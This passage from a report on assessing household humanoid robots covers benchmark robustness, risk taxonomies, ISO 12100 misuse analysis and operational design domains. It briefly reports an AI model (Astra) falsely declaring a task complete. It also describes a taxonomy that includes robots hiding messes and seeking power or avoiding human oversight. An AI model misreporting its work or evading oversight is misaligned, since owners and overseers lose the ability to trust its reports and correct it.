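| Background | 81.4% | 91.0% | 93.9% | 93.3% |
| Image noise | 79.0% | 78.6% | 89.3% | 84.0% |
| Position of objects, or extra objects | 68.9% | 68.7% | 77.6% | 82.1% |

Retraining on varied scenes nearly removed the camera problem but barely helped with the starting pose. MCF-Proto handled the starting pose much better but still failed in about one run in three. A maker who reports a large gain in robustness should therefore specify which kind of robustness improved.

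The fairly good scores for reworded instructions are misleading, because OpenVLA-OFT handled new wording largely by ignoring it. When Fei and colleagues gave the model no instruction, its success rate on one group of tasks hardly changed. Its success rate fell nearly to zero when they asked for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, because it tended to carry on with the original task. An owner who tried to correct such a robot by speaking to it might get no response.

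Fei and colleagues also tested pairs of changes over 2,000 repeated trials and found success rates consistently below what they would expect if the two effects were independent. This matters for home robots because a new house changes the lighting, layout and viewing angle at once.

### How far newer models have overtaken these tests

Some 2026 models have the same weaknesses. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) reports results for a version of Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 at three levels of difficulty. The model's success rate fell from 63% to 29% as the camera was shifted further, and from 59.5% to 16.5% as the readings of the hand's position became less accurate. Paraphrasing the instructions made almost no difference, but typing errors in them cut the rate from 61% to 42.5%.

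General-purpose AI models have done far better on some of the same tests. Chu and colleagues gave a coding agent, Claude Code running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the documentation and ordinary software interface of a simulated robot, but no robot training. The agent wrote its own programs to measure where objects were from depth images, and in about half its runs it used sensor readings to adjust or stop the motion. It succeeded on 91.8% of attempts across six groups of LIBERO-PRO tasks, compared with 12.8% for π0.5. The agent probably coped better with moved objects because its programs measured each object's position instead of relying on a remembered one.

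The Galbot Team (2026) found something similar with OpenAI's model in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*. Astra completed 49 of 50 attempts at simple one-armed tasks, mostly picking things up and placing them, while π0.5 completed 18. On harder two-armed tasks, Astra completed 13 of 50 attempts alone and 24 when it reviewed and corrected movements that π0.5 proposed. Astra never reached the goal in five attempts to walk a simulated humanoid through an obstacle course.

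Astra's abilities are also very uneven. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), it averaged 22.5% on a set of two-armed tasks, about three percentage points more than the best publicly available robot policy. It reached 60% on a pushing task where no public policy exceeded 1%, but it never completed a Mahjong tile task that one of those policies completed 90% of the time.

The simulators in both Chu's and Galbot's tests paused while the model generated each response. One 30-second run on Galbot's obstacle course needed 250 model calls averaging about 40 seconds each, or nearly three hours in all, and a real humanoid would have fallen over long before the calls finished.

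The zero scores from 2025 therefore no longer describe what the best general models can do in a paused simulation. They are probably still a reason to be cautious about the smaller VLAs that are fast enough to control a moving robot, which an assessor is more likely to find in a product.

### Tests on real robots

Real robots often fail even at tasks they were trained for. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) covers more than 800 runs with seven models on real hardware. ACT, an older imitation-learning policy, succeeded in 9 of 50 runs on familiar tasks and 3 of 40 on out-of-distribution ones. With so few runs, the difference could be due to chance. *LM-X* (2026) tested models trained specifically for seven tasks on four types of robot, with 20 trials per task. GR00T N1.7 succeeded in 50.7% of trials and the new LM-X model in 73.5%.

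Better training helps with unfamiliar objects. In *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), a model with extra pre-training scored 82.5% in a real-robot test with objects that were not in its training data, compared with 47.5% for a version without that pre-training. The test included only ten runs per task.

The strongest evidence that robots can generalise to new tasks comes from Physical Intelligence. Ai and colleagues tested the company's π0.7 model in four kitchens and two bedrooms that weren't in its training data, using 14 sequences of three to six instructions. They report that it had a high success rate and clearly outperformed earlier models. It could also put dishes in the bin and rubbish in the dish tub on request, the reverse of what its training recordings showed, so it was evidently following the instructions.

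Physical Intelligence's model succeeded 80% of the time when folding shirts with the heavier UR5e arms, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. The model had learned to fold laundry on other robots but had no folding data from this one. The company said the result matched that of experienced human operators trying the task on this robot for the first time.

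It is hard to tell how much a new task differs from those in a model's training data. Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.7* (2026), says that the model can perform tasks "never seen in its training data". The paper says, more cautiously, that with such broad data it is generally difficult to quantify how novel an instruction is. An assessor who has only the announcement should ask what the nearest training examples were.

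Results may also depend on how someone words the request. One of the researchers said in BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup, says its new robot brain can* that π0.7 succeeded 5% of the time in an early experiment with an air fryer, and 95% after about half an hour spent improving the explanation. An assessor can't tell from either number how often it would succeed with an owner's own wording.

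Results from real robots don't always hold in simulators, or vice versa. In *MESA* (2026), three Physical Intelligence models trained on real-robot data completed fewer than 2% of the intermediate steps in a new simulator. *MESA* cautions that rates this low can't be used to rank the models reliably or to establish how they would perform in the real world.

### What a success rate implies for safety

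If a robot operates a household's air fryer once a day and succeeds 95% of the time, the household should expect about 18 failures a year. If it succeeded only 5% of the time, the owner would probably give up within a week, after perhaps six or seven failures. Better generalisation therefore lowers the chance of failure per attempt but can raise the total number of failures, because people keep using the robot for the task. It also makes task creep more likely, since people will give a robot more new tasks if it succeeds at the first few.

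How much those 18 failures matter depends on what happened in each one. In 14 of the drawer runs that Chu and colleagues counted as failures, the robot opened the drawer 62 to 136 mm, but the benchmark required more than 140 mm. Falling short by that much would not harm anyone. In another run, the robot knocked over a bottle of ketchup, detected how it was lying, picked it up and put it in the basket, as the task required. The robot could not have recovered this way after knocking over a pan of hot oil.

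A benchmark like LIBERO checks whether the objects end up in the right place but doesn't record what the arm did on the way, so its success rate doesn't show how safe or unsafe the robot is. Sinha and colleagues ask for measures that grade failures by severity, which seems right. For the air fryer, a useful record would separate the runs that left the food on the counter from those that left the basket half open with the heat on. It still wouldn't settle how many runs are needed to show that the second kind of failure is rare enough.

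### A taxonomy of risks

Sinha and colleagues sort the risks of generalist robots into three groups. One is contextual hazards, where safety depends on the circumstances as well as the robot's own state. These include collisions, falls, and a blanket on a heater.

Misalignment covers behaviour that conflicts with what people want or value, even though the user meant well. A robot might make a sensible plan to fetch a bag of crisps and then crush them in its grip, or it might plan something it shouldn't do at all. The researchers also include rude gestures, sweeping rubbish under a rug to hide it, and seeking power by gathering resources or avoiding human oversight because this helps the robot finish its tasks. Robots often damage objects in testing, but the researchers support their concern about power-seeking only with general arguments and work on AI systems other than robots.

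The last group is adversarial actors, who can deliberately manipulate a robot's instructions, sensors or network connection to make it cause harm. This group also includes misuse, which Sinha and colleagues describe as ranging from "negligent boundary-pushing" to deliberate weaponisation. At the mild end, a user with no wish to hurt anyone makes a slightly unsafe request to see whether the robot will comply. Between these extremes, ordinary users come across unsafe behaviour through creative requests that the designers never anticipated.

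The owner who asks NEO to move the car belongs at the mild end or in the middle of that range, so "adversarial" is an odd label for them. The label could matter in practice if a company hands everything in the group to its security team, which would look for attackers and might never consider someone who is late for work and has a car blocking the drive. The hazard is the same whether the owner is curious, hurried or malicious, but preventing it takes different measures. A hurried owner may accept a clear refusal with a reason, while an attacker would look for a way around it.

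The taxonomy is more useful as a checklist of harms than as an explanation of their causes. A robot with a hedge trimmer could lose its balance (a contextual hazard), cut down the wrong bush (a misalignment failure), or injure someone while a teenager is misusing it (misuse). An assessor still has to work out which part of the system failed in order to choose a fix, since a stronger shoulder motor won't help a robot that can't identify plants correctly.

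### Why people expect too much

Liu and colleagues argue that a human shape leads people to overestimate a robot. They add that it affects how people give instructions, interpret errors and come to trust the machine. Someone who sees a humanoid as an understanding helper may leave out details they would spell out for a washing machine, or blame a mistake on clumsiness when the robot had ignored the instruction.

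Judging one ability from others works reasonably well with people, because someone who has some abilities tends to have related ones. An adult who can carry a tray upstairs and talk sensibly about kitchen safety can probably be trusted with a kettle. A robot's abilities depend on what its makers trained, and they aren't related in the same way. For example, no one would guess either of Astra's scores on the pushing and Mahjong tasks from the other.

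Fluent speech can make this worse. A robot may speak through a language model that is separate from the policy that moves its arms, so it could correctly explain how to iron a shirt without being able to iron one. Sinha and colleagues describe a similar mismatch, in which a robot produces a plausible plan and then acts against it. A robot can also wrongly report success. In one of the Galbot Team's simulated trials, Astra had to stand an egg upright and reported the task complete while the egg was lying on its side. An owner who heard such a report from another room would have little reason to check.

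These experiments show that a robot's steady movement, sensible talk and confident report are poor evidence that it can do a new task well. They don't show how strongly people rely on these signs. Liu and colleagues' claim about users is a psychological argument, so a maker can't use it to predict how far buyers will overestimate a particular robot.

Before launch, a maker could show people a short film of the robot folding towels, ask them to predict how often it would succeed at ten other chores, and compare their predictions with test results. If viewers expected the robot to iron safely nine times out of ten and it did so only four times, the maker would know that its advertising was encouraging people to use the robot for ironing.

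## Stating the intended use and the foreseeable misuse

Before anyone can judge whether a robot is safe, its maker has to write down what it is for and how people are likely to misuse it. The usual guide is ISO 12100, the general standard on machine safety from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. In it, ISO (2010) requires the designer to take five steps in order:

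1. Set the limits of the machine, including its intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse.
2. Identify the hazards, and the situations that expose people to them.
3. Estimate each risk from the severity of the harm and its probability.
4. Decide which risks need reducing.
5. Remove those hazards or reduce their risk.

The limits come first because they determine which hazards the team looks for. A team that starts with the robot will think of trapped fingers and battery fires, but it may not think of hot fat unless someone has written down that owners will probably want the robot to help cook a roast.

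Suppose a company plans to sell Alder, a two-legged household robot that weighs 35 kg and lifts up to 5 kg. Its three chores are folding laundry, tidying rooms and carrying plates to the sink. The instructions restrict it to dry, level, lit indoor floors and to requests from adults in the household. They also prohibit giving it anything hot or sharp, or letting it carry people or animals.

A draft of the next edition (ISO, 2025) lists what the limits should cover. For Alder, they would include the strength and experience of the people who instruct it, and bystanders who know nothing about robots, such as visiting children. The draft adds limits on the use of artificial intelligence, such as the type of training data. If Alder's maker recorded all its training runs in homes without pets, that fact belongs among these limits. Other limits concern Alder's reach, the working life of its joints,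 and surroundings such as wet ground.

A designer estimating a risk has to consider the worst harm that could realistically occur, even if it is not very likely. The draft warns against treating a lack of accidents as a sign of low risk, which matters for home humanoids because so few are in use. It also restricts comparisons with similar machines. For instance, someone who compares a band saw for meat with one for wood still has to assess the risks of each material. Alder's maker therefore couldn't reuse another robot's risk estimates just because both fold laundry.

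The standard does not cover harm to pets and property, though ISO notes that the same method works for it. The maker of a robot that will walk near cats and laptops should probably use the method to assess those risks too.

### Why warnings come last

ISO 12100 ranks the ways of reducing risk. The designer first tries to remove the hazard through design, for example by choosing a motor too weak to crush a finger. If that isn't practicable or isn't enough, the designer adds safeguards, such as a fence or a sensor that stops the machine. The instructions and warnings cover only the risks that remain.

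The measures come in this order because of how each tends to fail. A weak motor stays weak whatever the owner does, but people can defeat a safeguard, and a warning works only if someone reads it, remembers it and acts on it.

Suppose 10,000 households own an Alder, and each month 5% of them ask it to take a roasting tin out of the oven. That makes 500 requests a month. If Alder spills one tin in 50, and one spill in five scalds somebody, there will be 24 scalds a year. A warning that dissuades half of these owners would reduce that to 12 a year, while a heat sensor that makes Alder refuse 99 tins in 100 would reduce it to about one every four years. These numbers are invented, but a warning would have to dissuade 99 owners in 100 to do as well as that sensor.

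The draft also tells designers to consider how much people will want to bypass a safety measure. One incentive it lists is that the measure prevents them from doing a task, and every exclusion on a generalist robot does this. For example, if a robot won't touch the hot tin while guests are waiting at the table, its owner might wrap the handles in a towel so that the sensor reads a lower temperature.

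A maker can design fewer hazards out of a generalist robot than out of an ordinary machine. It can leave the blade off a machine that doesn't need to cut, but many of Alder's hazards come from things in the owner's kitchen. An arm that can lift 5 kg of wet washing can also lift 5 kg of hot fat, and weakening the arm would rule out both. So the maker has to rely more on safeguards that recognise objects and requests, which owners can often trick.

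### What the robot standards cover

ISO 12100 applies to all kinds of machinery, but it defines a machine as parts joined together "for a specific application", which a generalist robot does not have. If a standard for a particular type of machine differs from ISO 12100, that standard takes precedence, so an assessor also needs to know which robot standard applies.

| Standard | What it covers | Status in 2026 |
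|---|---|---|
| ISO 12100 | Risk assessment for machinery in general | 2010 edition current, with a revised draft dated October 2025 |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots in homes and businesses | 2014 edition current, with its replacement awaiting final approval |
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots and their installation | Revised edition published in 2025 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that must actively balance | Committee draft, with publication planned for about May 2028 |

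ISO 13482, which covers physical contact between robots and people, is the standard that best fits a home humanoid. ISO registered the final draft of its new edition for approval in July 2025. The edition was still unpublished when a guide to the standards for humanoids was written. The French news site Le Fil Robotique summarised that guide in *Robots humanoïdes* (September 2026).

An earlier draft of that edition (ISO, 2024) has no requirements for service robots that take part in road traffic or carry people, so a robot could meet every requirement in that draft without anyone having assessed it driving a car.

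The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 was the first major one since 2011, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025). *A3 Announces Revises Standard for Industrial Robot Safety* reports that the revision adds cybersecurity requirements and new classes of robot, each with its own requirements for the reliability of safety controls. However, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot that moves around, and ISO 13482 doesn't address industrial sites, according to a proposal published by the British standards body BSI. Neither standard therefore fully covers a walking humanoid in a factory.

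ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill that gap. It covers robots that could fall over if they lost power. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it, according to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. But ISO limits the draft to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it won't cover household robots. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls.

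UL 3300, from the American safety organisation UL, covers consumer and commercial robots for service, communication, information, education and entertainment. This could include home humanoids. An assessor who receives a UL 3300 certificate should ask which edition it refers to and which tasks the laboratory had the robot perform.

None of the four ISO standards addresses open-ended tasks in its stated scope. The draft of ISO 12100 probably comes closest, because it has new clauses on remote control and remote software updates, two of the ways robots acquire tasks. It also lists "unintended self-evolving behaviour" of artificial intelligence as a cause of malfunction. But a robot can fail at an untested task even if its neural network hasn't changed since it left the factory.

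A new request may even change which standard applies. Le Fil Robotique stresses that the standard depends on how the buyer uses a humanoid, whatever it looks like. If Alder's owner runs a joinery business from the garage and asks the robot to hold planks, the household robot becomes an industrial one while it does that work.

The research literature gives makers limited help here. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety and paid less attention to standards, which lagged behind the technology.

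### What makers of home humanoids exclude

Bernt Børnich, the chief executive of 1X, says that NEO can't pick up overly heavy, hot or sharp things, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. "Can't" might mean that NEO's hands are physically unable to, that software blocks it, or that 1X advises against it. The difference matters because ISO 12100 would class these as a design measure, a safeguard and a warning, respectively. Artificial Corner's *From AI Slop to Robotics Slop* says that several layers of safety systems prevent NEO from picking up such things, but a newsletter is weak evidence for a safety function.

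The exclusion is hard to reconcile with the tasks NEO is sold to do, which include unloading the dishwasher (Fortune, 2026). A dishwasher that has just finished contains hot plates and usually a few knives. Either NEO leaves these in the machine, the owner has to let the plates cool and remove the knives, or the exclusion is less strict than it sounds.

"Heavy" is just as unclear. In 2024, IoT World Today's *Humanoid Robot Designed to Automate Home Chores* gave NEO's limits as 154 pounds (70 kg) for lifting and 44 pounds (20 kg) for carrying. That carrying limit is 5 kg below 1X's current figure. Digital Watch's *Humanoid robot Neo arrives for homes* describes the robot as able to lift heavy objects. To apply the exclusion, an owner would need a weight limit, a maximum temperature, and some way to tell which edges count as sharp.

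It's also unclear whether the exclusion applies to 1X's remote operators. The company's example of a remote session is preparing for a dinner with guests, according to SMARTmania. That could easily involve hot dishes, even if 1X blocks cooking.

ISO 12100:2010 ties a robot's intended use to its instructions, so a remark in an interview doesn't set it. The exclusion needs to be in the manual. A general warning not to use the robot dangerously wouldn't be enough, since an owner who asks for the roasting tin probably doesn't think that's dangerous.

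### Eight requests to an invented robot

Alder's maker wants to advertise it as "help with anything around the house". Before launch, the maker's safety engineer collects and sorts requests from people in trial homes.

| Request | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fold the towels | Intended | This is a listed chore in a listed setting. |
| Put the toys away while a toddler plays beside the basket | Intended | Tidying is a listed chore, and homes with toys usually have children in them. |
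| Take the roasting tin out of the oven | Foreseeable misuse | Alder already carries plates in the kitchen, and the cook's hands are full. |
| Bring my suitcase downstairs | Foreseeable misuse | The owner has seen Alder carry laundry and won't weigh the case first. |
| Hold the baby while I answer the door | Foreseeable misuse | A tired parent needs help for a minute, and Alder has arms. |
| Move the car off the drive | Foreseeable misuse | The owner has an ordinary reason to ask, and engineers have shown robots driving. |
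| Hold my rope while I abseil from the balcony | Remote | Few owners have the equipment, and fewer would trust their weight to a 35 kg robot. |
| Stir the molten lead for my fishing weights | Remote | Very few owners cast metal at home. |

A family home normally has children in it, so the maker can't turn the second request into misuse by writing "keep children away" in the manual. Alder has to be safe near a toddler to be safe for one of its three advertised chores.

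The car is a harder case because ISO's draft excludes illegal misuse from the risk assessment, along with misuse that nobody could readily predict. The 2010 edition lists the same five steps without that sentence. Product law has its own definitions of intended purpose and misuse, which may not match ISO's. A robot driving on a public road would probably break the law, but on a private drive it might not. The owner would use the same words in both places, and the car could roll from the drive into the road within seconds, so leaving the request out of the assessment on legal grounds would be unwise.

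The engineer should keep a record of the requests they considered unlikely and why, because those reasons can go out of date. Ten years ago, asking a household robot to move the car would probably have been considered unlikely.

### Searching for misuse systematically

A list from trial homes contains only what those households thought of. Safety engineers have methods for finding the rest, and two of these methods suit a robot like Alder.

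One comes from ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles. It deals with hazards that arise when nothing is broken, because a sensor or program isn't good enough for the situation or because somebody misuses the function. Its misuse analysis considers who might misuse the function, in what circumstances, and whether the error lies in noticing, judging or acting. A short pass on the roasting tin might find these cases:

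- **Noticing:** a guest who has never seen the instructions asks Alder to fetch the tin.
- **Judging:** the owner has read them but thinks oven gloves on the robot's hands will make it safe.
- **Acting:** the owner says "get the tin", meaning the cold one on the counter, and Alder goes to the oven.
- **Deliberate misuse:** the owner knows about the exclusion and ignores it because dinner is late.

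These cases need different measures. A refusal with a reason would probably be enough for the guest. Alder could catch the slip of the tongue by asking which tin the owner meant, but only a block that is hard to bypass would stop the owner whose dinner is late.

The standard also covers indirect misuse, which makes harm from a hazardous behaviour more likely or more severe without causing the behaviour itself. An example would be letting a toddler sit at Alder's feet while it carries plates.

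System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every part works. The analyst names the losses and hazards, maps who or what controls each action, works out how each command could be unsafe, and then looks for what could cause this.

For the roasting tin, the loss is a scald and the hazard is hot fat near a person. The owner instructs Alder, its software moves the arm, and the cameras send back images, but nothing measures temperature. One of the owner's commands is "stop". STPA considers four ways in which a command can be unsafe:

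- **Missing:** the owner is in the next room when the tin starts to tilt, so nobody says "stop".
- **Given when it causes harm:** Alder freezes with the tin tilted, and the fat keeps pouring.
- **Badly timed:** the owner shouts only after the fat has reached the rim.
- **Wrong duration:** Alder stands still with 5 kg at arm's length until its motors overheat and the arm drops.

The second case is the most useful finding, because saying "stop" is the owner's main way to prevent an accident and here it could cause one. The misuse analysis of the request didn't reveal this. The last step of STPA is to look for an explanation. The maker might have tested "stop" only while Alder was holding towels, when freezing does no harm. The maker could then make Alder level a container before freezing, or exclude hot liquids altogether.

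Neither method estimates how often people will make a request, and neither can prove that the list is complete. Both depend on who takes part, so it would help to include someone who has recently cooked for guests with a toddler in the kitchen.

### When the advertising promises anything

Alder's slogan undermines this sorting. If the maker tells buyers that Alder will help with anything around the house, it has invited the request for the roasting tin. The maker can't then call that request unpredictable, and may struggle even to call it misuse. 1X makes an even broader claim, that NEO can turn any request into a capability. If Alder's maker said the same, handling the tin, the suitcase and even the molten lead would count as intended uses, with no evidence that Alder can do any of these safely.

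The designer has to assess both intended use and foreseeable misuse. A maker might argue that the manual overrides the slogan, and ISO 12100's definition of intended use partly supports this, but the manual would only move the tin from the first category to the second. The maker would still have to deal with the hot fat through design or safeguards wherever practicable.

The possible requests to a robot may be endless, but they involve far fewer kinds of hazard. A hot roasting tin, a boiling kettle and molten lead all involve heat, so a single temperature limit covers them, along with hot things that nobody on the team thought of. This approach works reasonably well for heat, weight, sharp edges and vehicles, but much less well where the danger depends on what objects are for, as with a blanket left on a heater that happens to be off.

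The maker could also advertise only the three chores. Fewer buyers would then expect Alder to cook, and the advertising would match the evidence. This would probably reduce sales, and it wouldn't stop every request. If Liu and colleagues are right about the effect of a human shape, owners will judge what Alder can do partly by its hands. A guest may also never have seen the advertisement.

The remaining option is exclusion by design, with Alder refusing every task that isn't on its approved list. Alder would then refuse an unexpected request instead of making an untested movement, provided that the controls during use work. The maker wouldn't have to predict each request, so this is the only option that would still work if the slogan stayed. A company should have such a block working before it promises "anything", and should otherwise narrow the promise.

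The block also has drawbacks. Buyers who paid for a general helper will be annoyed when it refuses, and some will reword the request until it goes through. The approved list also has to be precise. "Carry plates to the sink" could include a plate straight from the oven, a carving dish with the knife still on it, or a stack of twelve. Unless the maker specifies which objects and conditions each chore includes, Alder could scald someone while doing an approved task.

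## Describing the conditions and tasks a robot is approved for

Carmakers already have a format for describing the limits of an automated function, and the maker of a household robot can borrow much of it. The format describes the function's operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of conditions it is designed to operate in. The usual definition comes from SAE J3016, SAE International's document on the terms and levels of driving automation. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) reproduces that definition and notes that the conditions can include limits on weather, place, time of day, or the kind of road and traffic.

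Two systems can have very different domains. ASAM, an association that writes technical standards for the car industry, contrasts a slow shuttle that follows set routes among pedestrians and cyclists with a motorway system that works only on four-lane divided roads in dry conditions.

### Writing down a car's domain

Developers can use ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), better known as ISO 34503, to write an operational design domain (ODD) in a common format. They sort the conditions into scenery (things that stay in place, such as junctions and traffic lights), environmental conditions (weather, light and the data connection) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the automated vehicle). For each attribute, they give an objective measurement and state which values the ODD includes, excludes or allows only under a condition.

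ISO's example allows a car to drive only when rainfall is below 2.5 mm an hour, because "light rain" would be too vague. In an example of a conditional limit, a car may drive at up to 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain. A limit can also specify a duration, such as no more than two minutes of heavy rain.

*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) treats an ODD as the subset of possible driving conditions that satisfy a list of statements about attributes. A vehicle is inside its ODD when every statement is true of the current conditions, and outside it when any statement is false. A car with ISO's conditional limit is therefore outside its ODD at 50 km/h in light rain, although it may drive at that speed in dry weather and at lower speeds in light rain.

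ISO uses the term "target operational domain" for a separate description of the place where a vehicle will work. If this includes conditions that the ODD doesn't, the developer has to add measures to reduce the risk. A robot maker should expect this in nearly every home, since households don't keep their kitchens within a manufacturer's limits all day.

A car also has to detect an approaching ODD limit early enough to respond. ISO gives it three options: asking a person to take over, switching to a mode with reduced performance, or bringing itself to a minimal risk condition, for example by stopping at the roadside. Developers should test the system inside the ODD, across the boundary and outside it, where the system should refuse to switch on.

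### Why a robot's description needs more fields

An automated car does one task in many conditions, so its operational design domain (ODD) can leave the task out, but a generalist robot does many tasks, and the same kitchen can be safe for one task and dangerous for another.

*Task* also needs a more exact meaning than it has in conversation. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025) defines a task τ as

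τ = (p(s₀), l, R)

where p(s₀) is the range of starting situations and how likely each one is, l is the instruction, and R is a test that takes everything the robot did and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. By this definition, "empty the dishwasher" is one task when the dishes are cold and another when the machine has just finished, because the starting situations differ. R covers the whole run, so a maker could write it to return 0 if the robot swung a plate past a child's head on the way to the cupboard.

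*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) says that "indoor operation" is too broad a description of a robot's limits. It says a description should specify, among other things, the robot's configuration, tools, loads, types of object, workspace, kinds of contact, distance from people, communication conditions, types of task and supervision. It adds that tests with one gripper or load don't support using the robot with another.

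A workable description of what a household robot is approved for includes at least the task, the objects, any tool, the setting, the people present and the supervision. Changing one of these can change the danger even if the rest stay the same. Carrying a bowl across a kitchen poses a different risk if the bowl holds soup, if the robot has a knife in its other hand, or if a baby is on the floor.

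Under ISO 34503, when a developer includes a zone in a car's operational design domain, everything in that zone is included unless the developer explicitly excludes it. The same rule would be dangerous for a robot in a home, because listing "kitchen" would include the hob, the kettle and the knife block. A robot's description should instead exclude anything the maker hasn't listed.

### An entry for emptying a dishwasher

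Suppose the maker of Alder, the invented household robot, wants to add emptying the dishwasher to its three chores. Alder's instructions already prohibit hot and sharp things, and a dishwasher often contains both. The maker therefore has to define "hot" and "sharp" as limits that the robot can measure or a person can check. The values below are invented, and a real maker would need tests to support each one.

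| Field | Limit | Who or what checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Move clean dishes one at a time from the racks to a marked stretch of counter, leaving excluded items in the racks | An adult selects the chore in the app with a PIN, and Alder's cameras find the markers |
| Start | The programme has finished, the door has been open for 30 minutes, and the cutlery basket and any blades are out of the machine | The adult confirms each point in the app |
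| Objects | Ceramic or plastic plates, bowls and mugs, at most 30 cm across, 1 kg in weight and 40 °C; no glass or metal | Cameras check type and size, and wrist sensors check temperature and weight |
| Tools | None, and no gloves or covers on Alder's hands | The adult looks at the hands before starting |
| Setting | Level, dry floor; at least 100 lux at the racks; counter 85 to 95 cm high and within 1.5 m of the machine | The installer measures the floor and counter, the adult checks that the floor is dry, and Alder measures the light |
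| People | Nobody within 1 m of Alder; no animal, and nobody shorter than 140 cm, in the room | Alder's cameras |
| Speed | Hands move at up to 0.5 m/s, or 0.25 m/s if anyone is within 2 m | Joint sensors and cameras |
| Supervision | An adult on the same floor of the home; no remote operator | The adult confirms this in the app |
| Robot | The hardware and software versions that the maker tested, with at least 30% battery | Alder checks itself before starting |
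| At a limit | Put down any dish in a clear place, step back and tell the adult | The maker tests this response for each limit |

Writing the entry reveals several problems that the maker would have missed if it had written only "empties the dishwasher." Alder can't measure temperature, so the maker has to fit a sensor before it can approve the chore. The entry excludes pans because an infrared thermometer, the obvious choice of sensor, can read far too low on shiny metal. Alder can't weigh a bowl before lifting it, so the size limit has to rule out most of the heavy ones.

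The height limit is a substitute for age, which a camera can't measure. It would stop the robot for most young children, but also for any adult wheelchair user in the kitchen, who may particularly want its help. The maker would therefore have to find and test a better way of recognising children.

The floor is harder still. An adult may confirm that it's dry at the start, but wet mugs drip, and it may be wet by the tenth mug. The maker could have the adult put down an absorbent mat, or give Alder a reliable way to detect water on tiles. Detecting this kind of change during the task is a separate problem from writing the limit.

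An entry like this one would show a buyer how a robot such as NEO could unload a dishwasher without touching anything hot or sharp, though an owner may well be disappointed that the robot leaves the glasses, pans and cutlery for someone else.

### Where the numbers come from

The 100-lux limit should come from an analysis of hazards rather than a guess about what a kitchen normally looks like. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, start from a hazard and trace the events that could cause it. Their example is an automated parking system that fails to detect a pedestrian. They link this failure to conditions such as rain, fog, sun angle and lighting, and give each a unit and ranges of values. For Alder, the hazard might be dropping a plate because it misjudged an edge in poor light.

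They then refine the limits with simulated runs, from which a program learns rules for when the car is inside its ODD. One published rule rejects every speed above 43.79 km/h, while another accepts some speeds above 56.64 km/h in lighter rain, with the same limits on light, fog and sun. The first rule may be missing an upper speed, but a robot that received both would have contradictory instructions, so someone has to read learned limits carefully before they go into an approval.

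The limit also needs a margin. If Alder began to misjudge edges at 70 lux and its light sensor could be wrong by 20 lux, a limit of 70 would sometimes let it start at 50. A limit of 100 leaves room for that error.

### Counting the combinations

Suppose the maker chooses eight attributes of the chore to vary in testing: the type of dish, its temperature, its position in the rack, the light, the floor surface, the counter height, the distance to the nearest person and the battery level. With four values for each, there are 4⁸ = 65,536 combinations for a single task. At five minutes a run, testing each combination once would take about 227 days without a break. A ninth attribute with four values would quadruple the testing time.

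Engineers often reduce the work by testing every pair of values instead, so that at least one run has a cold plate in dim light, another has a warm plate in dim light, and so on. Eight attributes form 28 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of values, making 448 combinations in all. Each run covers 28 of them, and a standard table from the design of experiments covers all 448 in 32 runs, which would take under three hours.

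This works well if most failures depend on one condition or on two together. Pairs are worth testing on robots, since Fei and colleagues found that two changes together lowered success rates more than their separate effects would suggest. But 32 runs can include at most 1,792 of the 3,584 combinations of three values, so at least half of them are never tested.

Some dangerous failures happen only when three conditions occur together. Osborne and Hawkins, in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, describe a delivery robot that could be effectively blind if the light level was 11 lux or less and both its lamps and its infrared camera had failed. Tests could cover every pair of these conditions without ever combining all three.

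Even for pairs, coverage means only that each combination has occurred in at least one test. If Alder drops one warm plate in five in dim light, a single run will still usually succeed. The tests also miss values between the four chosen ones, and attributes nobody thought of, such as steam that fogs the camera when the door opens. Listing the combinations doesn't establish how much test evidence is needed to show that Alder is safe inside the domain.

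### York's method for choosing what to describe

Osborne and Hawkins, of the University of York, accept that a complete description of an open environment could be "intractable". They suggest starting with a rough description and adding a detail only when a safety analysis shows it is needed. They developed the approach on robots meant to carry small packages around an office.

The team's first description included little more than rooms, corridors, walls, doors and a lift. Later analysis identified objects that the robots' sensors might miss, so the team tested a cardboard box, an office chair with five castors and a transparent container under different lighting. No single sensor could detect all three in every condition. This gave the team a reason to describe lighting and object transparency in detail, while details like carpet colour could be left out. Alder's maker could decide in the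 same way whether "dishes" needs a separate category for glass.

So far they have applied the approach to only one system. But the same university has built similar ideas into a full method, which Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, set out in eight stages:

1. Define what the system does by itself, the domain in which it works and the scenarios it may meet there.
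2. Identify hazardous scenarios, each of which combines a scenario, a state of the surroundings and a decision by the system. For Alder, one might be carrying plates, a toddler in the doorway, and the decision to keep walking.
3. Specify how the system must operate to control those hazards.
4. Turn that specification into safety requirements for each level of the design.
5. Show that the design can meet the requirements.
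6. Look for dangerous failures that the design itself could introduce.
7. Show that the system stays acceptably safe if it leaves its domain.
8. Verify that the finished system meets its safety requirements.

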